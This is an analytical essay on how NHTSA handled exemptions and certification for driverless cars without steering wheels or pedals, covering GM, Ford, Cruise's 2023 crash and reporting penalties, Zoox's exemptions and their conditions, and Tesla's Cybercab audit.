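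In the same notice, NHTSA suggested that it could quickly approve a very small number of vehicles under tightly managed conditions, or deny a petition when the company failed to answer its questions in time. It did neither with GM's petition.

In 2022 NHTSA proposed nearly the same terms for Ford and the Origin as it had set for Nuro. It noted that the Origin would probably need more terms because it carried passengers and could go faster than 25 mph. It also asked whether it should weigh energy use, wheelchair access, service to poorer neighbourhoods and the effect on jobs. NHTSA can legitimately consider these factors in a public-interest finding, but it did not indicate how an applicant could pass or fail on them.

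### What waiting cost the applicants

In October 2020 Cruise announced that GM would withdraw the first petition and apply for the Origin instead, according to The Star's *Cruise, GM to seek US okay for self-driving vehicle without pedal* (2020). The Origin petition was then pending for more than two years. When GM shelved the vehicle in July 2024, it said it wanted to avoid an "uncertain path to regulatory compliance", as Shepardson (2024) reported for Reuters. Cruise, which had built hundreds of Origins by then, switched to a new version of the Bolt.

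It is unclear how much of the loss the delay caused. GM took a $583 million charge for halting Origin production, but it halted production in November 2023, a month after a serious crash. Fortune's *GM-owned Cruise has lost interest in cars without steering wheels* (2024) pointed to that crash, state restrictions on carrying passengers, and the wait for federal approval. Still, GM's explanation is believable, because a company building a vehicle for mass production needs to know whether it will be allowed to sell or operate that vehicle.

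Ford's case is weaker evidence that delay does damage. NHTSA's notice of the withdrawal, *Ford Motor Company* (2023), gives no reason for it. But Ford had announced in October 2022 that Argo AI, the company developing its driving software, would close, and after that Ford had little use for an exemption.

GM had argued in 2018 that every day of delay meant more deaths. That is true only if the cars would have been safer than human drivers, which NHTSA was trying to find out. The delay also did not keep Cruise's software off the road, because Cruise was running it in Bolts that still had steering wheels and pedals and so needed no exemption.

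NHTSA does not have to explain its thinking when a company withdraws a petition, so even after three petitions, later applicants did not know what evidence would have satisfied the agency.

### The crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi, a driverless Bolt, hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She was seriously injured.

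In this case, the car pulled over after its software misjudged the kind of collision it had been in and did not detect that a person was underneath. Pulling over is meant to be the safe response when something goes wrong, and Nuro and Ford both described similar manoeuvres in their petitions as a safety measure.

Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA under the agency's 2021 Standing General Order on crash reporting. At that time a company had to file a first report within a day and update it on the tenth day. Cruise described the collision but left out the dragging. It also met with the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which had issued its permits, and showed it a video of the crash. The department later said that the video ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

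Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers it hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that its staff had meant to show it all, but that a poor internet connection had interfered in some of their meetings with regulators. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it aloud. The lawyers blamed bad judgment and an adversarial attitude to regulators, rather than a plan to deceive them.

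California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a crash.

The federal penalties came much later. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for filing incomplete reports and to accept extra reporting duties for at least two years. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into GM Cruise self-driving vehicles over pedestrian risks* (2025).

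These sums were trivial for Cruise, which had lost more than $8 billion since 2017. Losing the permits hurt far more, and California took them away in only three weeks because it had issued them and could revoke them. NHTSA had no permission to revoke, because the Bolts hadn't needed any from it.

### What NHTSA could not see

NHTSA depended on Cruise for its first account of the crash, and most of what Cruise wrote was accurate. An omission like this is hard to spot from the report alone. This one came out because there was a video and more than one agency was asking about the crash.

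An exemption with Nuro's terms would have given NHTSA more information, but it might not have closed this gap. The timeline that NHTSA proposed to require for the Origin, like Nuro's, covered the 30 seconds before a crash, but in San Francisco the dragging came after the first impact. Reports on vehicles that pulled themselves over were due only every 90 days, and NHTSA would have had to suspect that something was missing before it asked for more. A simple fix would have been to require the full recording, from 30 seconds before the impact until the car's final stop.

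A reporting rule also misses incidents outside its scope. Crash reports, for example, leave out a car that blocks a street without hitting anything. Two months before the crash, the heads of San Francisco's transport agencies sent NHTSA a list of incidents in which Cruise cars had interfered with traffic (Tumlin and Chang, 2023, *Supplemental Comments & Updated Recommendations from City and County of San Francisco*). They knew of no agency collecting data on the new kinds of hazard that driverless cars create. The Origin terms would have captured some of these incidents, but the Standing General Order did not.

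NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Since 16 June 2025, companies have had five days to report the more serious crashes, such as those in which an airbag goes off, according to the trade publication Automotive Dive. The law firm Covington (2026) called the changes modest and noted that NHTSA was still following up on the reports. In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating another company, Avride, after reviewing the company's crash reports and footage of several incidents.

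The extra days may give companies time to write better reports. They would not have improved Cruise's report, because Cruise staff had seen the video by the morning after the crash. I think the use of footage in the Avride case is more encouraging than the change in deadline, because footage lets NHTSA check a company's account of a crash.

### Why the decisions took so long

NHTSA first tried to speed up its handling of exemption petitions in December 2018, when it dropped the completeness check. Previously, according to the rule that made the change, the agency told applicants what was missing and set their petitions aside until the information arrived. GM's first petition had been waiting for 11 months when NHTSA dropped the check, and the agency invited comments on the petition less than three months later.

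But GM then waited another 19 months without a decision before it announced that it was giving up. The rule had sped up the public comments but not the decision. When NHTSA refused to reconsider the rule in April 2020, it described the intended effect as getting comments sooner, so the rule achieved its stated purpose.

The steps required by law explain little of the delay. The comment periods for these petitions were only 30 to 60 days before extensions. Nuro completed the same steps, and Zoox later did so in about 11 months. But the law set no deadline, which allowed the delay.

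NHTSA may have been short of staff, but the evidence is indirect. The agency said in 2019 that it had historically received only one or two safety-based petitions a year, most of them about a single function of the vehicle, so it was not well set up to review a car that departed from 16 standards. It also published its notices on GM's first petition and Nuro's on the same day, though GM had applied nine months earlier. The notices on Ford's petition and GM's petition for the Origin also came out together and share long passages, though Ford had applied more than six months before GM. Ford seems to have been waiting for something other than a review of its own petition, which could have been an available lawyer or a decision by senior officials on how to treat all such vehicles.

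In the same years, however, NHTSA granted hundreds of imported automated vehicles demonstration exemptions, which required it to prove less.

Missing evidence is the best explanation for why GM's first petition ended without an exemption, since NHTSA said publicly that the tests were missing. It is less convincing for the Origin, because GM and Cruise filed answers in March 2023 and NHTSA still had not decided when the crash happened more than six months later. The crash then gave the agency an obvious reason to hold back.

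NHTSA can deny an inadequate petition, so missing evidence also does not explain why it never denied these. To deny them, it would have had to publish its reasons, which would have required deciding how good an ADS must be to replace a driver and how a company could show that its ADS was good enough. I suspect these unanswered questions caused more of the delay than the law or staffing did. NHTSA had no deadline, so it could leave them unanswered.

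In June 2025, NHTSA told companies in a letter that it expected to decide most requests "within months rather than years" (NHTSA, 2025). It also planned to give applicants clearer instructions and to introduce the updatable terms that became the Operational Authorization. Updatable terms address GM's problem of a vehicle whose abilities keep changing. They are a better idea than the 2018 rule because they make the decision easier.

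The early results are mixed. NHTSA said it would publish the instructions "shortly", but it put them out for comment 13 months later. Zoox's 11 months count as months rather than years, but HOLON, another company with an automated vehicle, was still waiting in the autumn of 2025. NHTSA first invited comments on HOLON's petition in November 2024 and later reopened the comment period until 29 October 2025, according to its notice of the reopening.

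The June 2025 promise is not binding. According to Covington, a bill before Congress in mid-2026, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, would give NHTSA one year to approve or deny an exemption. Under that deadline, NHTSA would have had to decide on GM's first petition by January 2019, and it would probably have refused. GM would then have learned what was missing almost two years before it gave up, and so would Ford.

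## Zoox's robotaxi, 2022 to 2026: from demonstration rides to a commercial exemption

In July 2022, the same month that NHTSA invited comments on Ford's petition and GM's second one, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, said it did not need an exemption because it had certified its vehicle as meeting every applicable standard. The vehicle is an electric car that can drive in either direction and has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA doubted the certification, and Zoox eventually applied for an exemption. In July 2026, Zoox became the first company to obtain a commercial exemption for a passenger vehicle with no manual controls.

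### Certifying first

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a two-page summary of the case, called Zoox an outlier for certifying such vehicles itself when it could have sought an exemption. But Zoox had few options in 2022. NHTSA offered demonstration exemptions only for imports, and Zoox built its cars in the United States. Zoox was also too new a manufacturer to use the legal exception for test vehicles. That left the commercial exemption, which GM had already given up on after waiting almost three years.

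The certificate depended on how one reads the standards. NHTSA had accepted that a self-driving vehicle does not need a driver's seat or certain manual controls. Zoox argued in its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) that this left the status of the remaining controls unclear, and that it had certified the cars in good faith on a reasonable reading. NHTSA maintained that some hand and foot controls, along with wipers and mirrors, were still required even in a car without a driver.

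In September 2022 the agency sent Zoox a Special Order, a formal demand for information, asking for the basis of the certificate. In its reply that November, Zoox stressed that it would own and maintain the whole fleet, so it could fix any safety problem quickly and completely. Owning the fleet does not affect whether a car has the equipment the standards require, but it is a good reason to trust a company with an exemption, and NHTSA's later terms depend on the same control over the fleet.

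In March 2023, NHTSA opened a formal investigation of the certification, which covered 64 vehicles. Agency staff inspected two of them, and in December 2024 NHTSA sent Zoox a report listing multiple apparent noncompliances.

Zoox asked for a demonstration exemption in June 2025, on the understanding that it could keep running its cars while NHTSA considered the request. Zoox still thought the agency could settle the matter by issuing an interpretation, an official reading of the existing standards. An interpretation in Zoox's favour would have covered any number of vehicles, indefinitely and without conditions. NHTSA insisted on an exemption, which allowed it to set a time limit and conditions.

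On 4 August 2025, NHTSA granted the exemption and closed the investigation without a final ruling on the certificates. It mentioned no penalty in its summary, but Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that its vehicles complied with the standards. The exemption applied to all the vehicles under investigation except some from the 2023 model year, which Zoox had stopped using on public roads.

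This outcome gave companies little reason to ask first. GM and Ford petitioned and never got an answer, while Zoox was already driving its cars on public roads when it applied. Zoox risked having to recall the cars if they were formally found noncompliant. But 29 months passed between its announcement and the inspection report, and a company can learn a lot about its vehicle in that time.

### The demonstration exemption

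NHTSA could grant Zoox's request because it had changed its policy in April 2025. The statute behind demonstration exemptions doesn't distinguish between imported and American vehicles, but the agency had written its regulations only for imports. In an open letter, NHTSA said it would consider American vehicles too. It began deciding requests one at a time while it worked on permanent procedures. Zoox's request was the first it granted, 60 days after the company asked. In NHTSA's announcement, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy presented the decision as a way for America, rather than China, to lead in self-driving cars.

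In its permission letter, NHTSA (2025) set 28 conditions. One barred Zoox from earning revenue from fares. The company had pointed out that the statute does not expressly prohibit commercial activity, but had also offered to run the demonstration without fare income. Zoox still needed the commercial exemption to charge for rides.

Zoox could operate only in listed areas, on roads with speed limits of up to 40 mph in Foster City, California, 25 mph in San Francisco, and 45 mph in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. Zoox could not run the cars in heavy rain, snow, fog or smoke, in winds above 25 mph, or on icy or flooded roads. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty at all times, ready to make any car stop or pull over. Staff could drive a car remotely only for short jobs such as recovering or repositioning it.

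NHTSA also limited Zoox to running 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of driving, supplied certain metrics for August and met with the agency. Zoox could meet this condition by handing over the data and giving reasonable consideration to NHTSA's feedback, which makes it less strict than a test that a company must pass before it expands. The public copy of the letter shows no minimum level for the metrics, but NHTSA redacted their description, along with several other operating details that Zoox had claimed were confidential.

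The reporting conditions also covered what happens after an impact, which addressed a weakness that Cruise's San Francisco crash had exposed. Zoox had to notify NHTSA of any crash or injury within one business day and then supply video of the entire event.

It also had five business days to report traffic citations, unexpected lane departures, and any car stuck in a travel lane for more than two minutes. San Francisco's transport agencies had complained in 2023 that nobody was collecting data on such hazards.

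Each month, Zoox had to list:

- system failures and unplanned disengagements of the ADS
- unplanned input from a remote assistant or anyone else to keep a trip going
- attempts to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop after a failure
- losses of connection lasting more than 15 seconds
- acceleration or braking above 0.5 g, or above 95 percent of the car's or the ADS's maximum deceleration if that was lower

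The last threshold was stricter than Nuro's 0.7 g. Zoox also had to report each vehicle's monthly mileage so that NHTSA could work out how often these events occurred, which it cannot do from its industry-wide crash reports. Injuries abroad had to be reported too if they involved a Zoox vehicle substantially similar to the exempted ones.

The conditions on software were less clear. Zoox could install a later version as long as it had at least the same level of functionality. But the company needed permission for any change to the vehicles' capabilities, and had to allow NHTSA at least 45 days to respond. A new version that handled left turns differently could arguably fall under either rule.

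The permission lasted one year, until 4 August 2026, and NHTSA could modify, suspend or revoke it at any time. Within 15 days of its end, Zoox had to prove that it had exported or destroyed the vehicles, or certify that it would keep them off public roads. Vehicles built under a commercial exemption do not have to leave the road under such a requirement.

### The commercial application

Zoox applied for the commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, 18 days after it received the demonstration exemption. It asked for two years and 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period, the most the law allows. NHTSA's grant took effect on 31 July 2026, 343 days after the application.

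More than half of that time, 201 days, passed before NHTSA invited comments. According to its Federal Register notice, the agency used this period to ask for more information about the vehicle's design, the ADS and how the service operates. Zoox sent written answers in January 2026, and then an owner's manual, an airbag label, and guides and training material for emergency crews. NHTSA's new application instructions could shorten this stage if applicants supply such material at the start.

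One of the 120 comments, from the transport union federation TTD (2026), urged NHTSA to refuse the exemption. TTD wanted a federal framework for automated vehicles instead of a decision about one company. If NHTSA did grant the exemption, TTD wanted it to require data on every significant departure from expected performance, including malfunctions, remote interventions, lost connections and "clustering", when several vehicles bunch together. The demonstration letter already covered most of these, though not clustering as such.

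Trade groups took the other side. MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, argued that designs other than those written into the standards can serve the same purposes. CTA, the consumer technology industry's association, told NHTSA that automated vehicles would help older and disabled people get around and would reduce crashes caused by human error. Zoox's service would have to be available and accessible to help those people. Whether it would reduce crashes depends on how well Zoox's software drives compared with people, which can't be determined from a general claim about automated vehicles.

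TTD's objection resembles the one the Center for Auto Safety made against Nuro, and it has the same practical limit. Refusing the exemption would have stopped Zoox from charging for rides in this vehicle, but it would not have produced a federal framework. Companies whose robotaxis keep manual controls would have carried on as before.

### Braking without a pedal

NHTSA exempted the car from parts of eight standards. Four deal largely with visibility: defrosting, wipers, rear visibility and window glass. One covers lamps, one covers brakes, and two protect occupants in a crash. NHTSA (2026) concluded that the car was at least as safe overall as "a vehicle that complies with all applicable FMVSS".

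For Nuro, NHTSA compared the vehicle with a hypothetical version of it that met the standards. That comparison is harder to make for Zoox's robotaxi, because the brake standard assumes that a person will operate the brakes.

To stop in time, a car needs brakes that are powerful and reliable enough, and someone or something to apply them soon enough. FMVSS No. 135 sets requirements for the brakes but not for when the driver applies them. Engineers can test the brakes on Zoox's car too, by having a computer apply them instead of a driver's foot.

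Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, made a similar distinction when he discussed the grant with Shepardson for Reuters. He said the systems on the Zoox "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", which fits the equipment, including the brakes. He added that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the ADS would operate appropriately, which leaves open whether the software will use that equipment well.

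Separating the two makes a finding of equal safety much easier to reach, but it overlooks that a person at the controls can press a brake pedal if the automated system fails to brake, which Zoox's passengers cannot do. Whether this makes Zoox's car less safe depends on what it is compared with. If the comparison is a compliant car that runs the same software with nobody at the controls, removing the pedal doesn't make the car less safe, because nobody would be there to press it. If the comparison is a car driven by a person, Zoox's is as safe only if its software brakes as well as the person would.

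*NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes NHTSA's rationale for the grant as a comparison with a human-driven vehicle. The agency's own wording is less demanding, because it makes the comparison with a vehicle that complies with all the standards. Such a vehicle need not have a human driver, since a company can fit an automated driving system to an ordinary car without permission.

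The exemptions from occupant protection probably have more to do with where a warning goes than with how well the car protects people in a crash. FMVSS No. 201 deals with people hitting the inside of the car, and No. 208 includes the rules on seat belts and airbags, but the grant covers only portions of each. When NHTSA listed its planned updates to the standards in July 2026, the only changes it named for these two concerned sun visors and warning labels. No. 208 calls for an airbag warning on the sun visor, which is awkward to apply to a car with no driver's position, and Zoox had submitted its airbag label for review. NHTSA had also required a seat belt at every seat during the demonstration.

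### The terms

The commercial exemption lets Zoox charge fares and run a far larger fleet, but many of its conditions resemble those of the demonstration. The right-hand column below draws on Baker Donelson's summary of the new conditions, Shepardson's report and NHTSA's notices.

| Subject | Demonstration exemption, August 2025 | Commercial exemption, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | Listed vehicles only, with at most 50 running at once at first | Up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months |
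| Fares | No revenue from fares | Paid rides allowed, but no sales of vehicles to the public |
| Places | Named areas, withheld from the public in detail | Zoox must publish maps of where the vehicles operate |
| Weather | No driving in heavy rain, snow, fog or smoke, or in high winds | No driving in adverse weather |
| Children | Nobody under 8; under 18 only with an adult | No unaccompanied passengers under 8 |
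| Remote staff | A trained assistant always on duty | Trained assistants always available; all remote operators in the United States |
| Regular reports | Monthly, including disengagements, failures and mileage | Monthly, including disengagements, lane departures and citations for moving violations |
| Software | Later versions allowed if they keep the same functionality | Zoox must disclose major software and hardware releases |
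| Emergency stop | A remote assistant must be able to stop each vehicle | Zoox must be able to halt the whole fleet if there is an imminent safety risk |
| End | 4 August 2026, after which the vehicles leave public roads | Production may continue until 31 July 2028; the terms last for the life of each vehicle |

The maps are a clear improvement. NHTSA had withheld the appendix on operating areas from the public copy of the demonstration letter, so residents could not learn from it which streets the agency had approved. The rule on children appears looser, since it seems to allow a small child to ride with an adult.

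The fleet-wide stop resembles the "stop order" that NHTSA earlier required of Nuro. Zoox can stop its whole fleet because it keeps every car under its control. A manufacturer that sold its cars to thousands of owners would find it harder to take them all off the road at once, which is one reason the ban on sales to the public matters.

### How an Operational Authorization works

NHTSA sets the detailed limits on Zoox's service in Operational Authorizations, replaceable letters that it introduced with its new approach to terms. If Zoox wants to enter a new city or drive in heavier rain, for example, it asks for a revised letter. NHTSA can also act without a request, and Shepardson reported that the agency would adjust the conditions according to how the vehicles behave. In its guidance, NHTSA promises to discuss the conditions with applicants before granting an exemption and to avoid burdening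 them unduly.

The public has a smaller role in this. People could comment on Zoox's application and its possible terms, and they can read each letter once NHTSA puts it in the docket, but the guidance describes no comment period before the agency issues a new letter. A city that objects to Zoox's expansion could petition NHTSA to modify the exemption, though the cars might already be there by then.

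The guidance is also vague about evidence. NHTSA expects to widen a company's permission as its ADS develops, and it will have monthly reports, crash videos and notices of new software to base that decision on, but it has not explained what record would justify a larger area or a higher speed. The condition Zoox had to meet before running more than 50 demonstration vehicles at least specified what to submit. If NHTSA set a similar condition for each new stage and published the threshold, companies would know what to aim for and outsiders could check the decision.

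In return for this vagueness, NHTSA can decide sooner. In its July 2026 notice on the new framework, NHTSA explained that it can now focus on what a vehicle can currently do and address abilities it gains later in future letters.

The letters also give NHTSA a faster way to intervene than ending the exemption, which requires formal findings and a published notice. According to Baker Donelson, NHTSA can modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion. The cars cannot operate without an authorization, so suspending one would ground the fleet even though the exemption remained in force. NHTSA had no comparable power over Cruise in 2023, when California had to act first.

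### Terms that reach the driving

Morrison's remarks point to a tension in the grant, because NHTSA found the car as safe as a compliant one but still regarded the quality of its driving as something to watch. In Nuro's case, the agency had held that the ADS's ability was not relevant to the safety finding, and that the agency had no legal basis for using an exemption's terms to add a new safety standard. Yet most of Zoox's terms concern the ADS or the people who support it.

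The statute allows this because it treats the findings and the terms separately. When NHTSA invited comments on Zoox's application, it said it could use terms to ensure that the exemption was in the public interest. The driving can therefore affect where and how Zoox operates even if it isn't considered in the comparison of equipment.

Most of the terms also set no standard for how well Zoox's software must drive. They restrict the conditions in which it can drive, require the company to report its mistakes, and provide for a halt if those mistakes become too dangerous. Baker Donelson's summary includes no maximum rate of crashes or disengagements.

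The distinction is harder to draw once Zoox asks to expand. If NHTSA refused to let it into another city because its cars stop in traffic too often, the agency would in effect be enforcing a performance standard. The Safety Act requires formal standards to be objective, and NHTSA normally has to propose them and take comments, but it could apply this one to a single company by letter.

That is a serious objection to using the letters for long, but a weaker one to using them now, because there is no agreed measure of good driving that NHTSA could put in a standard. If the agency had waited for one, Zoox would have been left in the same position as GM and Ford.

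The letters also don't cover every robotaxi company. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, dominates the American market, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Its current fleet does not need the federal approval that Zoox's design does, so NHTSA cannot use an Operational Authorization to limit where Waymo drives. Tesla has taken a third route with its Cybercab. Zoox gets the closest federal oversight because it removed the pedals and asked for permission, whether or not its software is worse than its competitors'.

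NHTSA intends to replace this arrangement with general rules. Baker Donelson notes that the agency wants Zoox's reports partly to help it develop a national standard. NHTSA's July 2026 announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, which included the grant, also describes a $5 million consortium that will gather data for performance standards over three years.

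Zoox's newest cars could face less federal oversight of their driving than its oldest if NHTSA changes its equipment rules before it has a performance standard for the ADS. NHTSA exempted Zoox from eight standards and has proposed or announced changes to all of them except the one on window glass. It expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once these changes are complete. Zoox could then certify new cars itself, this time with NHTSA's agreement, and those cars would need no Operational Authorization. Its older cars would remain under the exemption's terms for life.

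### Older cars and paid rides

Until July 2026, NHTSA's regulations limited an exemption to vehicles manufactured on or after the date it took effect. This would have excluded Zoox's demonstration fleet, which the company had built before it received the commercial exemption. On the day it granted that exemption, NHTSA published an interim final rule to remove the restriction. Such a rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. NHTSA argued that the statute had always left it free to decide which vehicles an exemption covers. It later gave the public another 30 days to comment, at the request of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry group.

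The change makes sense for a fleet like Zoox's. A car built a month before the grant is as safe as an identical one built a month after. Under the old regulation, Zoox could have charged for rides only in the later car, and the earlier one would have had to leave public roads when its demonstration permission ran out, unless NHTSA renewed that permission.

But the old restriction also gave companies a reason not to build noncompliant vehicles before asking for an exemption. A company that expects NHTSA to cover its existing fleet later risks less by building first. NHTSA can limit this effect by deciding case by case whether to include older vehicles. It could refuse to include any that a company had put on the road without a valid certificate or exemption. To apply that approach to Zoox's earliest cars, NHTSA would have had to rule on whether their certificates were valid, which it never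 did.

Paid trips in Las Vegas could begin as early as 10 August 2026, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas*. That was only ten days after the grant, so Zoox would have had little choice but to use cars it had already built. The federal exemption did not replace state permission. Zoox told Smart Cities Dive that it was working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides. California still had to issue permits before Zoox could charge passengers in San Francisco.

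### The smoke recall

Zoox had recently recalled its software when NHTSA granted the exemption. The recall concerned how the cars navigate heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics.

NHTSA's demonstration conditions had already ruled out driving in heavy smoke. A company can easily comply when smoke is forecast by keeping its cars in the depot, but it cannot plan for a building that catches fire along a route. NHTSA had let the cars depart from the conditions when necessary to react safely, but the ADS, or a remote assistant watching through the car's cameras, still has to recognise the smoke and choose a safe response.

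The same is true of many limits that an Operational Authorization might contain. Officials can check from a map whether a car has left its permitted area, but a ban on driving in certain weather protects people only if the system can tell that the weather has changed. NHTSA therefore needs evidence of that ability before it relies on the ban. Fire scenes would be a sensible test, since they combine poor visibility with emergency crews on foot.

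NHTSA granted the exemption despite the recall, and there is a reasonable case for that decision. Its recall power applies whether or not a vehicle has an exemption, and Zoox could correct every affected car because it owned them all.

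## Tesla's Cybercab, 2026: deployment without asking for an exemption

On 3 September 2026, five weeks after Zoox received its exemption, Tesla began offering paid rides without one in a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas. The Cybercab is a two-seat electric taxi, similar to Zoox's vehicle, with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the car as meeting every applicable standard, the approach Zoox had tried in 2022. NHTSA opened an investigation of the certification the same day.

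Tesla's board chair, Robyn Denholm, acknowledged in 2025 that the company would fit a steering wheel and pedals if it had to, according to Carscoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel*, and Tesla later tested prototypes that had both. Tesla had not applied for an exemption when the service began, WardsAuto reported. An exemption would have fit its plans poorly. Tesla says its Texas factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, 50 times the number an exemption allows, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has promised to sell the car to the public for under $30,000.

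### Whether a rule written for a driver applies without one

Tesla has not published its legal reasoning, but NHTSA has shown which argument it expects. The agency's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) requires the company to list every requirement for passenger cars that it considers inapplicable to the Cybercab, including any it rejects because the standard was written with human drivers in mind. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, calls this last argument the core of Tesla's likely defence.

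Tesla can argue from the purpose of the standards that a requirement meant only to help a driver does not apply to a car without one. FMVSS No. 104 requires windshield wipers and No. 103 requires a defroster. In *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026), a proposal to amend both, NHTSA wrote that they rest on the assumption that a person needs a clear view through the windshield to drive safely. The agency tentatively found it "impracticable" to apply them to a vehicle that nobody inside can drive.

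The wording of some standards helps Tesla too. FMVSS No. 108, on lamps, requires a turn signal that cancels itself when the steering wheel rotates. A car without a steering wheel cannot have such a signal, so one can read the rule as covering only cars with steering wheels. NHTSA reasoned similarly about Nuro when it said that a rule requiring a belt at every seat does not require any belts in a vehicle without seats. The Cybercab also lacks an accelerator pedal, but *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* (Cannon, 2026) reports NHTSA's confirmation that no standard requires one.

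The brake standard is much harder for Tesla to get around. FMVSS No. 135 provides that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." The Cybercab has service brakes, and the sentence contains no exception for cars that brake by computer. Tesla could argue that the standard is meant to make cars stop in time, and that the pedal is only how a driver applies the brakes. A rule written that way would be sensible, but NHTSA's wording requires the foot control itself.

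Nuro's case also counts against the argument from purpose. NHTSA agreed that the vehicle had no use for mirrors, but still required an exemption to leave them off. If a standard did not apply to vehicles for which it served no purpose, Nuro would not have needed an exemption. The cap and the safety findings that Congress attached to exemptions would then restrict only the companies that chose to ask for one.

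NHTSA's proposals to rewrite the standards also suggest that the current ones apply to vehicles without manual controls. The agency describes these vehicles as currently facing "regulatory barriers" and would add an exception for them to each standard, which it would not need to do if the standards already did not apply. Tesla can reply that agencies sometimes amend a rule just to remove doubt about it. It can also cite a January 2026 Federal Register notice, which concedes that some requirements are based on technology from the 1970s or 1980s and do not reflect today's vehicles, but a rule can be out of date and still be in force.

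Based on the text of the standards, Tesla has a plausible case on turn signals and a weak one on brakes. It has to be right about every standard, because a single violation makes the car illegal to sell.

### Controls that come off

Tesla may have a different defence. NHTSA asked whether a person can drive the Cybercab with temporarily attached controls, and whether Tesla relied on such controls when it certified the car. A Cybercab with a clip-on wheel and pedals might satisfy the brake and turn-signal rules at certification.

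Tesla would then have to justify removing the controls, because the Safety Act forbids a manufacturer to make required safety equipment inoperative. NHTSA asked how the removal fits with that ban. This defence is also hard to reconcile with the first. A company that attaches a brake pedal to comply with the brake standard has more or less accepted that the standard applies. Tesla could still use one argument for some standards and the other for the rest, which may be why NHTSA asked it to explain its basis for each standard separately.

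### The audit and its possible outcomes

*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the one-page document that NHTSA used to open Audit Query 26002, estimates that the investigation covers 1,000 vehicles. Few were on the road at the time. Tesla had 45 Cybercabs registered in Texas on the morning after the launch, according to *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (Rooprai, 2026).

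The Special Order followed on 10 September, with 21 requests. NHTSA asked how Tesla decided which standards applied, and whether it had shown compliance with each by physical tests, engineering analysis or simulation. It demanded any evidence that the car does not comply, including from tests that Tesla considered invalid. It also asked where and in what conditions the cars operate, and how Tesla plans to expand.

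A Tesla officer had to swear that the answers were complete and correct. Failing to answer fully or truthfully can cost the company $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million, and anyone who falsifies or withholds information risks up to 15 years in prison. These penalties depend on the answers, not on whether the Cybercab complies.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the public version of its reply is a single sentence claiming that the entire file is confidential business information. Only NHTSA can read the answers. Zoox also kept parts of its application secret, but the public could see which standards it wanted to depart from. Test data may well be a trade secret, but it is harder to see why a company's reading of a published regulation should be one.

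NHTSA does not appear to have announced any finding by early December 2026. If Tesla's answers satisfy the agency, it can close the query. If not, it can formally decide that the car violates a standard and order a recall, requiring Tesla to repair the cars, replace them or refund their owners. Repair could mean fitting a brake pedal and mirrors. The government can also seek civil penalties and ask a court to stop further sales.

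Tesla and NHTSA could also settle with an exemption, as Zoox and NHTSA did. The roughly 1,000 cars under investigation would fit within the cap of 2,500 cars a year, and since July NHTSA has been able to extend an exemption to vehicles built before it was granted. But Tesla would have to accept that cap on a product it wants to build in the hundreds of thousands.

The query does not stop Tesla from running the cars or building more. The company told investors in October that it aimed to deliver Cybercabs to a small group of customers by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). Musk said Tesla would keep most of the cars. Each one it sells makes a later recall harder, because a private owner may be slow to return it or may rely on it for income.

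### Rewriting the standards

Tesla has reason to think the disagreement will not last. In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls" in vehicles that no human will ever drive, Carscoops reported. When NHTSA announced the audit in September, it said it had eight rulemakings under way and hoped to finish them "in the coming months".

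NHTSA has been working on this since February 2018, when it first asked the public about such barriers. When it amended its crash-protection standards in 2022, it defined "manually operated driving controls" as controls within an occupant's reach that the occupant can use for sustained steering or control of speed. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* calls this definition the linchpin of the current proposals, since each treats vehicles without such controls differently. A car with both an ADS and a steering wheel would still have to meet every existing requirement.

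NHTSA would drop the wiper and defroster standards completely for vehicles without manual controls, but it could still treat a manufacturer's failure to keep the car's sensors clear of dirt and ice as a safety defect. The brake proposal removes only the requirement for a pedal or hand control and keeps the limits on stopping distance. The brake proposal is the better model where a standard serves two purposes, because it keeps the part that protects people outside the car.

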